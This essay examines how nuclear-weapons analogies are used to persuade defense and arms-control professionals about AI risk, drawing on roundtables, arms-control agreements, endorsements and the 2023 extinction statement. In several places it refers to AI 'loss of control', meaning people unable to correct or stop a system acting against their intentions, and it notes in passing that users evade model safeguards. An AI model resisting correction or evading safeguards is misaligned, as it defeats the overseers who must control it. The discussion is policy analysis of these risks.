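# Nuclear weapons analogies in persuading defense and arms-control audiences about AI risk

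## The nuclear precedents and the audience that knows them

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons are a standard part of the debate over AI policy. Researchers, company heads and campaigners who warn about advanced AI often use them when addressing soldiers, deterrence planners, treaty negotiators, weapons inspectors and diplomats. These professions already accept that a technology can put whole societies at risk, and they have dealt with one that does for eighty years. Some speakers claim only that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while others propose copying a particular nuclear institution, such as a treaty or an inspection agency.

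The same professionals also encounter AI as a component of nuclear forces, in software that sorts satellite images or helps interpret missile warnings. It helps to separate the question of whether a machine should have any part in a launch decision, which is about nuclear weapons, from the question of whether governments should handle AI as they handled the bomb, which is about AI. A general with firm views on launch decisions may have none on AI treaties. In July 2026, 20 specialists discussed both subjects in one day at the *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, held by Pugwash, an organization of scientists that works for disarmament.

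### The risks behind the warning

Speakers use the comparison to convey the dangers of misuse, loss of control and a destabilizing race. Misuse is the easiest for nonproliferation specialists to recognize, because their field has always tried to stop weapons and the means to make them from spreading. With AI, the danger is that someone obtains a capable model and uses it to break into computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case from 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

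Loss of control is harder to translate. AI researchers mean by it a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A warhead pursues no goals, and the nearest things in nuclear experience are accidents and unauthorized launches. The audience also associates "control" with nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists in that field worry about who holds the authority. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions. According to the Pugwash report, this could happen if officials under pressure approve a machine's recommendations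 without being able to recognize its errors. They may then control the decisions in name only. Those officials have handed over their judgment, whereas AI researchers fear a case in which people try to take it back and cannot. A launch officer may therefore agree that loss of control is a danger but have a different problem in mind.

In a destabilizing race, rivals build or deploy a technology faster than they can make it safe because each fears coming second. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that such motives will push organizations to rush deployment and cut corners on certification and testing. His point is partly about institutions. Misperception, poor communication and bad incentives contributed greatly to the worst moments of the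 nuclear age, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and sound engineering alone would not have prevented those crises.

### Four precedents

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers set it up in 1942. Its main sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. It employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. Its scientists exploded a test device on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later a single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Private firms took part, and built and managed the workers' towns, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, but the government ran the project and decided who could know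 about it.

Panda draws attention to a part of the Manhattan Project's history that is less convenient for advocates of a crash program than its speed. Before the first test, the project's scientists understood that the bomb had no single "secret" that could be kept to stop other states from building one, because the physics was becoming common knowledge. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Even after American aircraft had picked up the radioactive traces, analysts argued over whether they came from a weapon.

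Once there were two nuclear powers, strategy centered on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. Nuclear deterrence came to depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If one side could destroy all of the other's weapons by surprise, it would have a reason to strike first. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to fire early in any crisis, before losing the weapons. Both reasons weaken sharply once each side has enough weapons that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. The superpowers therefore buried missiles in hardened silos and hid others in submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960. Planners take a direct interest in AI because deterrence depends on these weapons surviving. The Federation of American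 Scientists warns that an attacker might use AI to find hidden forces, which would bring back the pressure to use them or lose them.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counts 191 member states in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* and notes that members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Panda calls the treaty a crowning achievement of the nuclear age. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and those meetings have gone badly. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes the deadlock over Iran that ended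 the 2026 conference, after failures in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain. An AI expert who praises the NPT to people who attended those conferences should expect a mixed reception.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a speech that President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations approved its founding Statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957, with headquarters in Vienna. From the start it had to promote nuclear technology and guard against its military use. The NPT later gave it the task of verification, which means checking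 whether parties to an agreement are keeping it. The agency does this through safeguards, a system of declarations, material accounting and inspections. Its inspectors can find a violation but have no forces to stop it. Under its Statute, the agency must notify the UN Security Council of questions that fall to the Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace.

### Who is listening

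The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that politicians tend to draw analogies from their own experience, from events that marked their generation and from the last war. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) adds events so notorious that every generation knows them. By that reasoning, a person's career is a fair guide to which nuclear comparison will mean most to them.

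Deterrence planners have worked on targeting, early warning and the survival of forces under attack, so they know second strike from experience. They habitually ask what an adversary could do, regardless of its stated intentions. Treaty negotiators know the NPT and the agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited particular missiles and warheads. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in early 2026. Negotiators have learned how much can depend on the definition of one item. Inspectors know the IAEA's safeguards and will want to know what there is to count.

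Specialists in weapons safety work to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorized use. Their laboratories descend from the Manhattan Project, but their own experience is with safeguards such as coded locks on warheads and the vetting of everyone who handles them. Diplomats know the politics of the NPT and the IAEA, including the resentment of states that gave up a weapon others kept. Many people have worked in more than one of these fields, but few of them have built an AI system. The Pugwash report describes the knowledge gap as mutual, since AI companies often lack nuclear expertise.

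Almost nobody now in office worked on the Manhattan Project. It fits Mumford's category of notorious events, which everyone knows about but hardly anyone remembers firsthand, so it is probably the easiest precedent to use loosely. Inspectors, by contrast, will immediately correct a speaker who misdescribes an inspection.

People with first-hand knowledge still disagree, however. Drawing on Bob Woodward's reporting, Mumford recounts how members of George W. Bush's administration thought about Vietnam as they planned the war on terror. Colin Powell, who had served there, worried that the new war lacked a coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld concluded from Vietnam that pauses in bombing were a sign of weakness. Panda notes that nuclear veterans have likewise argued for decades over how deterrence works and whether anyone can control escalation once it starts.

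### What an analogy does for a decision-maker

A leader who reasons by analogy sees that a situation shares some feature with an earlier one and so expects the same outcome. In *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions to fight in Vietnam, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that leaders use analogies to think through choices as well as to defend choices they have already made. In Khong's account, analogies help leaders do six things: define the situation, assess the stakes, find a remedy, predict whether it will succeed, judge whether it is right, and recognize the dangers.

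President Harry Truman's response to the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950 illustrates all six. Truman likened the invasion to Hitler's early moves in the 1930s. By that comparison, the invasion was outright aggression, though others might have seen a civil war. The stakes were very high, because Hitler's unopposed gains had ended in a world war. The remedy was to intervene, and it seemed likely to work because early resistance was believed to have been capable of stopping Hitler. Standing up to an aggressor was also a moral duty, and appeasement seemed far more dangerous than intervention. That autumn Chinese armies entered the war, a development with no counterpart in the 1930s.

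Speakers who compare AI to nuclear weapons begin in much the same way, by saying that AI is a technology of mass destruction and that survival is at stake. The remedy they propose depends on which precedent they have in mind. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for building the technology first, second-strike deterrence for threatening rivals, the NPT for limiting who may have it, and the IAEA for sending inspectors. A listener can therefore accept everything a speaker says about the danger and still favor the opposite policy.

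Skeptics think officials choose first and find their analogy afterwards. *Another Munich crisis?*, published on the Australian security policy site The Strategist, similarly argues that people who reach for historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. Khong's answer is to look for officials who use an analogy repeatedly and in private, where they have no public to win over, and to ask what the analogy explains that other motives do not. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson chose gradually increasing air attacks on North Vietnam and sent 100,000 troops, rejecting both withdrawal and much heavier force. A wish to contain communism explains why Johnson fought, but not why he fought in that way. Memories of Korea explain both, since the lessons officials drew from that war favored intervening but also avoiding provoking China. The argument is good for Vietnam, though a framework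 in which an analogy can do six different jobs is hard to prove wrong, and separating an analogy's influence from that of ideology or domestic politics takes an unusually full archive.

An analogy used only for justification is still meant to persuade, and it can fail with an expert listener. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to Eisenhower comparing the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser's seizure of the canal with Hitler's first moves. Mumford treats the letter as a deliberate use of the 1930s to win American support for military action. Eisenhower knew that history well, having commanded the Allied armies in western Europe against Hitler. The United States opposed the attack on Egypt and pressed Britain into withdrawing.

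### What scholars have found in the comparison

The fullest survey of the nuclear comparison in AI research is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined nuclear keywords with "artificial intelligence", then followed up their reference lists. The 43 works included in the survey all dealt mainly with AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements to cover particular uses of AI.

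They fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These authors study the years around the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success.
- **International security and strategy.** Most scholars here reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, as electricity has. Stafford and colleagues instead combined the fear behind arms races with the first-mover advantage behind patent races. In their model, investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.
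- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model and a frequent target. Mauricio Baker gives one of the more hopeful accounts, arguing that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Authors borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, for instance the rule that a developer must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

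Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that states have controlled, while AI is largely software, changes quickly, and is developed by private firms. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. It gives scholars concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry. It also provides warnings about what failed or would fail, and it makes bold options easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, serves the last two purposes. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which is a warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead. Yet great powers did seriously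 discuss the idea, so a proposal for international control of AI is not absurd on its face.

This is a convincing defense of the comparison as a research tool, but it carries over poorly to persuading officials, which Hatz did not test. The method selected people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying for lessons about AI, so it is unsurprising that they found some. A warning that helps a scholar may also hurt an advocate. A scholar learns something from a study showing that IAEA inspections would not work for AI, but an advocate who came to propose an IAEA for AI loses the case for that remedy. The bold options have a similar weakness. Governments considered giving up their atomic monopoly in the late 1940s because a bomb had just destroyed a city and the sense of crisis was widespread. None of the 43 works establishes that reminding officials of that moment makes them similarly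 open to bold options.

### Judging whether an audience is persuaded

Evidence of persuasion comes in four strengths, the weakest of which is evidence of attention. Herzog and colleagues report that more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological risks. Their attendance shows that they thought the subject worth discussing. The Pugwash report on the Rome workshop is also evidence of attention, since it includes a warning against reading it as a consensus statement.

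It is stronger evidence of persuasion when listeners say in an interview, a survey or the record of a meeting that they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Public endorsement, such as signing a declaration, also attaches their names and puts some of their reputation at risk, though signatories may agree on little beyond the sentence they signed. The strongest evidence is support for a particular policy: a vote, a budget line, a treaty text, or testimony in favor of a specific measure with specific drawbacks.

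People do not always pass through these in order. An official can support limits on chip exports because of rivalry with China, without considering loss of control. A general can fear superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task) and still oppose every proposed treaty. Even a vote for a policy does not show that the nuclear comparison persuaded the official who cast it. To show that, one would want to know what the official thought beforehand, or to find evidence that the comparison influenced private deliberations, as Khong did for Vietnam. Such records are rare for decisions about AI, because most are too recent for the archives to be open.

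An analogy's soundness does not determine whether it persuades officials. Speakers often choose nuclear comparisons for the people best able to spot the errors in them.

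## The February 2026 roundtable: nuclear specialists judge the comparison

On 10 February 2026, more than 60 people who work on national security, nuclear forces and AI policy met in Washington to discuss what AI policy can learn from the nuclear age. The hosts were the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Nuclear specialists usually comment on the comparison individually, in speeches and articles, but at this meeting a group of them discussed it together. The federation published an account in March.

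The participants came from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute paid for the meeting and the report. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Representative Donald Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, gave a policymaker's view, but the report does not record what they said. Their presence shows only that the subject can attract attention from members of both parties. The hosts also commissioned two papers for participants to read in advance. Ankit Panda wrote about what the nuclear age can teach people who think about AI. Austin Long of MIT, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, wrote about AI in nuclear forces.

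### What the room accepted and rejected

Participants largely accepted that AI is dangerous in something like the way nuclear weapons are. They agreed that both technologies could cause a catastrophe, could set off a destabilizing arms race, and have civilian as well as military uses. They also saw a similarity between today's controls on advanced computer hardware and early efforts to control nuclear materials and equipment.

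The participants balked at concluding that similar dangers call for similar institutions. They raised the familiar objection that private firms, not governments, lead AI development. The consequences of using a nuclear weapon are certain and fairly well understood, but the risks from AI are uncertain, keep changing, and arise in civilian life as much as in war. Participants also thought that a wider variety of people could misuse AI, because users can often get around a model's safeguards. They doubted that a body modeled on the IAEA would fit or that anyone could create a complete AI version of the nonproliferation regime. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, since the U.S. government is not the main builder of AI systems and cannot manage them through secrecy or direct control.

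Speakers suggested small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments by companies, exchanges with allies and regular meetings of experts, rather than a grand institution. Some pointed to biologists, who have debated whether to hold back from dangerous research before anyone forces them to. Participants also wanted the US government to rely on existing corporate and tort law, under which people can sue a company that harms them.

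It is hard to say how widely the participants shared these opinions, because the report attributes them to "participants" or "several speakers" without giving numbers, and it warns that no individual necessarily endorses the policy options. The participants' conclusions were also not independent of what they had read. Panda's paper had already warned against treating AI hardware like bomb material and had called an NPT-style bargain for AI a tall task. It counts in the report's favor that its funder wants governments to take advanced AI seriously, since a report written to please the funder would probably have been more supportive of treaties and inspectors.

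### Panda's paper

Panda begins by writing that if one believes AI may have catastrophic consequences, it is natural to look for precedents in how people managed earlier technological upheavals. The paper therefore assumes the danger without trying to prove it, so even a reader who agreed with all of it would not have been persuaded of the danger by a nuclear comparison.

He then stresses that the bomb was an odd weapon, an explosive of unimagined power that worked best as a political tool. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to avert them. Panda thinks events proved more complicated, because nuclear-armed states still rely on their armed forces for much more than deterrence. Along with deterrence, the nonproliferation regime, inspections, American alliances and negotiated limits all helped make the bomb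 tolerable, so an AI expert who borrows deterrence alone leaves out most of what helped.

The bomb had no secret that a government could keep. Panda doesn't say whether AI has one, only that the two cases are similar in some ways and different in others. He also notes that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, which is fortunate because inspectors can say largely in advance how much material is too much. He doubts that anyone can do the same for compute.

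Panda's most practical suggestion is to vet anyone who operates or maintains AI in a sensitive post, as the United States vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. The program has had lapses, but he considers the principle sound. He adds a reason that has no nuclear equivalent, which is that some people have reportedly changed their behavior after dealing with AI systems. An armed service could adopt vetting without a treaty or a rival's consent. However, vetting would not help with loss of control in the AI researchers' sense, where the operator cannot stop the system.

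Panda also asks how anyone would know that a transformative AI had arrived. The United States announced the atomic bomb on the day it destroyed Hiroshima, but Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviet bomb existed long after its 1949 test. A breakthrough in AI might go unrecognized for some time, whichever country made it. That would be a problem for any agreement meant to take effect when AI reaches a certain level, because someone would have to recognize that AI had reached it. Panda thinks AI may never have a moment like Hiroshima, and that its effects could instead spread slowly through armies and economies, as those of electricity and aviation did. He calls this one of the strongest reasons not to draw too many lessons from the early nuclear years.

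Panda warns about organizations that rush to deploy AI. He also says a treaty to cap compute would need to give strong and weak states different reasons to join, as the NPT did.

The paper is better at raising questions than answering them, which is probably the right use of the history. Panda credits some of its ideas to Iskander Rehman, whose essay for the Modern War Institute, *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, found only "a partial utility" in the parallel. Panda has since sharpened his criticism, publishing an essay with Chris LaRoche in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 on the trouble with the analogy. That same month, *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), written with James McKeon, called the analogy troubled but named verification as one area where it still offers guidance. Even that guidance is sobering, since Panda and McKeon think politics has hindered nuclear verification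 more than technology has.

### From advanced AI to nuclear command and control

Long's paper turned to a different subject, the use of AI in nuclear command and control. He divides command and control into five functions and assesses how much risk and benefit AI would bring to each. He considers logistics and maintenance among the safer uses. Machine learning already does much of the first sorting of American satellite images, and Long thinks it may prevent mistakes such as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He expects AI to add only a modest risk of false alarms in early warning, because computers already do much of the work there.

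Decisions about using nuclear weapons are harder to classify. An American president has a binder of reference material, the Black Book, to help with an urgent choice. Long imagines putting its pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then letting the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally letting it recommend courses of action. Each step looks reasonable after the one before, but each is probably riskier. He puts Perimetr at the far end, a semi-automated Soviet system that, once activated, could enable a launch without further orders from the leadership if certain conditions were met. Long does not discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI in general. He mentions the rebellious computers of *WarGames* and *Terminator* mainly to say that such films are a poor guide.

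Much of the recorded discussion followed Long's lead. Participants listed eight ways of using AI in nuclear forces and tried to rank them by risk. One panelist argued that slow human channels give leaders time to calm a crisis and that faster machines would take away some of that time. The policy options in the report have the same focus.

| Policy option | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
| Set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions | Launch authority and the tools that advise leaders |
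| Build a special testing regime | AI in nuclear-related systems |
| Favor low-risk uses and stop them from creeping into sensitive ones | Maintenance, logistics, image sorting and similar tasks |
| Create channels for sharing information | Government, AI companies, national laboratories and the armed forces |
| Build norms step by step | Red lines for dangerous uses, shared testing practices, crisis stability |

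Only the options on information sharing and norms apply much beyond nuclear systems. None of the five options would limit what AI companies may build or address loss of control over advanced AI.

The organizers had given half the agenda to AI and nuclear risk, so it would be unfair to say that the specialists diverted the meeting. *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) describes an earlier roundtable that the organizers held in February 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also funded. The narrower subject also appeals to nuclear specialists because AI is already part of their work. The head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission. And because the government owns those forces, it can restrict AI in them without persuading a company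 or a foreign rival.

The same thing has happened at meetings with other organizers. In July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts gathered in Chicago for the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. Their declaration dealt with AI by calling for human control of nuclear command and for a rule that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. A year later Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, spoke to another assembly of laureates in Italy. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) warned of a "loss of effective human control", by which he meant control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

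Kimball also raises the wider danger in a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), which cites leading technologists who fear that automated AI research could produce systems beyond human understanding or control. Kimball argues that governments can no longer treat AI and nuclear war as separate problems, but all the remedies Kimball proposes are for nuclear forces.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison puts too much emphasis on AI in weapons. The objection has some merit, because a speaker who opens with warheads gives the audience a reason to talk about them. But nuclear specialists can also apply ideas from their field to advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which makes many Americans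 uneasy, to the power of a few company heads to release AI models that could harm millions. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* likewise urges nuclear policy experts to help shape the future of AI.

### A first agreement or a substitute?

Governments have at least reached some agreement on the narrower subject. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima in November 2024, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged the nuclear powers to publish policies to the same effect, and Russia and the United States each restated the principle in reports for the 2026 NPT review conference, according to Kimball. All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes have therefore endorsed it in some form. Such unity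 is unusual for these states, which could not agree on a final document at the conference.

One objection is that the promise requires no sacrifice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader wants to hand over the launch decision anyway. Elected leaders would face an outcry, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power with anyone or anything. Perimetr partly answers this objection. Long explains that the Soviet Union automated part of its retaliation because it lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between its civilians and its officers. A leader with the same fears might be tempted to use AI. The promise therefore rules out something that a nuclear power once came close to doing, although Long too calls such agreements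 the "lowest-hanging fruit".

A more serious problem is that leaders could keep the promise and still start a war because of AI. A president who receives a false picture from a machine and then orders a launch has kept full control in the sense that Biden and Xi meant. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, opened *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) with the Biden–Xi agreement as a sign of growing consensus. His *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) called the agreement an important starting point but suggested that the gravest risks may lie elsewhere, in AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe to be true. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*,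 similarly argue that today's systems could flood leaders with information in a crisis and make their blind spots worse.

Arms-control groups mostly accept this criticism and want to build on the agreement. Kimball calls a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of enforcement. He wants them to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and to bar AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets. He also wants regular reports on military uses of AI, backed by independent audits. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, also presents the agreement as only a starting point. Even that starting point is not entirely secure, since the State Department dropped a promise of human control over nuclear weapons that had appeared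 in its first draft of a declaration on military AI in 2023.

For someone worried about advanced AI in general, the agreement offers much less. It doesn't limit how capable a model companies may train or what they may release. It might help indirectly, if agreeing on something easy leads Washington and Beijing to agree on something harder. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to major military action of any kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

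The November understanding covers ordinary military AI as well as superintelligence, and it does not restrict the building of superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, said that "SI", or superintelligence, should not act autonomously in major military operations. But the White House had said in September that the two leaders would use "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

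The Biden–Xi statement has not prevented further talks, and their scope has grown. But two years later, the two governments have announced no limit on developing frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. The incident channel probably deserves the most attention, because a serious AI incident need not involve a weapon.

### Veterans who address the wider danger

At the Chicago meeting, Angry Planet interviewed Mallory Stewart, who was assistant secretary of state for arms control, verification and compliance under Biden. She and many of the other experts there found the nuclear metaphor faulty. Stewart says that weapons programs change but the underlying capacity of a nuclear weapon does not evolve, while that of AI does. The bomb did change a great deal between Hiroshima and the thermonuclear missiles of the 1960s, but each change took a large state program, and negotiators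 could usually say what they were limiting. A treaty that defined dangerous AI by the models of 2025 would already be out of date. Stewart's objection is therefore a strong argument against copying nuclear regulation, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is as dangerous as the bomb, since a risk that keeps growing could turn out to be worse.

She also says that people who want to highlight the risks must find a way to reach an audience that hopes AI will give it greater power. The nuclear comparison may not help them do that, because officials know nuclear weapons as a source of power as well as a danger.

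Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who commanded a bomber squadron and a wing with a nuclear mission, is much friendlier to the comparison. In a Stars and Stripes article (2025), he opposed any role for AI in a president's nuclear decisions, warning that AI systems make things up and that an enemy could feed them false data. He also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's report of incoming American missiles. His column *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), published thirteen months later, urges readers to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to existential risks from AI.

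Maness is the clearest example of a nuclear veteran who uses the comparison to warn about AI as a whole, but this does not show that the comparison changed his mind. In 2025 he was already complaining about unaccountable technology companies and opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. He may have used the comparison because he knew nuclear policy well and expected readers to respect it.

### Former officials and a book about extinction

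No one at the roundtable is on record as going as far as several former security officials did in 2025, when they endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone.

Jon Wolfsthal's endorsement is the most interesting. A former senior director at the National Security Council, he led the Federation of American Scientists' work on global risk and took part in the project behind the February roundtable. He wrote that the authors make a compelling case that artificial general intelligence would almost certainly lead to human annihilation. He also thought that companies' incentives would keep them building it unless governments acted together. So at least one veteran of nuclear policy has accepted a view of the danger close to that of the people warning about advanced AI.

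Fiona Hill, also a former senior director at the National Security Council, praised the book's analysis of why a powerful AI would have no need for humanity. In her endorsement, printed in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* on the book's website, she calls on people to step back from the brink of self-annihilation. She doesn't compare AI with nuclear weapons, though the phrase sounds like Cold War language. Shanahan began by saying he was skeptical that AI's current course would lead to human extinction, as Zvi recorded in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, but he supported precautions because AI is changing so fast. MIRI, the research institute where the book's authors work, also published praise from R. P. Eddy, a former director at the council, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds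 It, Everyone Dies"*. Eddy demanded guardrails, and Spaulding said the issue deserved attention whether or not one agreed with the book's predictions.

None of the five gave a nuclear comparison as their reason. They cited the book's argument, companies' incentives or the speed of change. Blurbs are short, so they may have had other reasons that did not fit. A career spent on catastrophic weapons may also make a person readier to believe in another catastrophe, with or without an analogy. Still, these endorsements provide no evidence that the nuclear comparison persuades security officials.

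### The missing experiment

The roundtable also cannot show whether the nuclear comparison changes people's minds about AI risk. The guests had agreed to spend a day on AI and nuclear risk, so they presumably took both seriously already. Nobody published a measure of their opinions before and after the discussion, and no similar group discussed AI without the nuclear comparison. If some guests left more worried, the cause could have been Panda's history, Long's account of command and control, or an informal conversation.

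No published experiment or survey appears to have tested whether a nuclear framing changes how officials or the general public view AI risk. A result from the public might not apply to people who know the NPT in detail.

A test would be fairly easy to design. The organizers of a future roundtable could send half the guests a paper comparing AI with nuclear weapons and the other half a paper of equal length comparing it with pandemics or aviation. They could ask everyone, before and after reading, how likely a catastrophe is and whether they would support a particular inspection or licensing scheme. With sixty guests, 30 in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Adjusting for each guest's earlier answers and repeating the exercise at several meetings would both help.

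## The 2023 extinction statement: ranking AI with nuclear war

Two years before those endorsements, hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed a single sentence that put AI beside nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and a short text would let them do so and see how many others agreed.

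Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that Meta's leaders did not. A few signatories had worked on nuclear weapons issues. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore directed a center on strategic weapons, and Alan Robock is a climate scientist who studies the effects of nuclear war. Some arms-control professionals therefore found the statement acceptable, though their signatures don't show what persuaded them.

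### Equal priority or equal danger

The signatories agreed only on a priority. Two risks can deserve equal priority even if one is more likely, the other is worse, or one is easier to reduce. The statement contains no probability, no explanation of how AI would kill people and no remedy. It also mentions pandemics, which have little in common with missiles, so its point was very probably not that AI resembles a weapon.

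Many people took the statement to make a bolder claim, that AI is as great a risk as nuclear war, and the organizers encouraged this reading. The headline of their press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". Journalists repeated the comparison, as in Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. A widely reprinted news story, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, said AI could create "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war. Specialists have read the statement similarly. Gibbons, a nuclear policy scholar, cites it as a case of people equating the two risks.

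The press release, which the signatories did not sign, also drew a historical analogy that is not in the statement. It quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and said the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

Defense officials who read the statement as giving AI risk equal priority with nuclear war will ask how much money and staff the problem deserves. If they instead take it to mean that AI is a similar weapon, they will ask what it destroys, at what range, and who has one, and the people giving the warning have no good answers to those questions.

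### Why the comparison is reasonable

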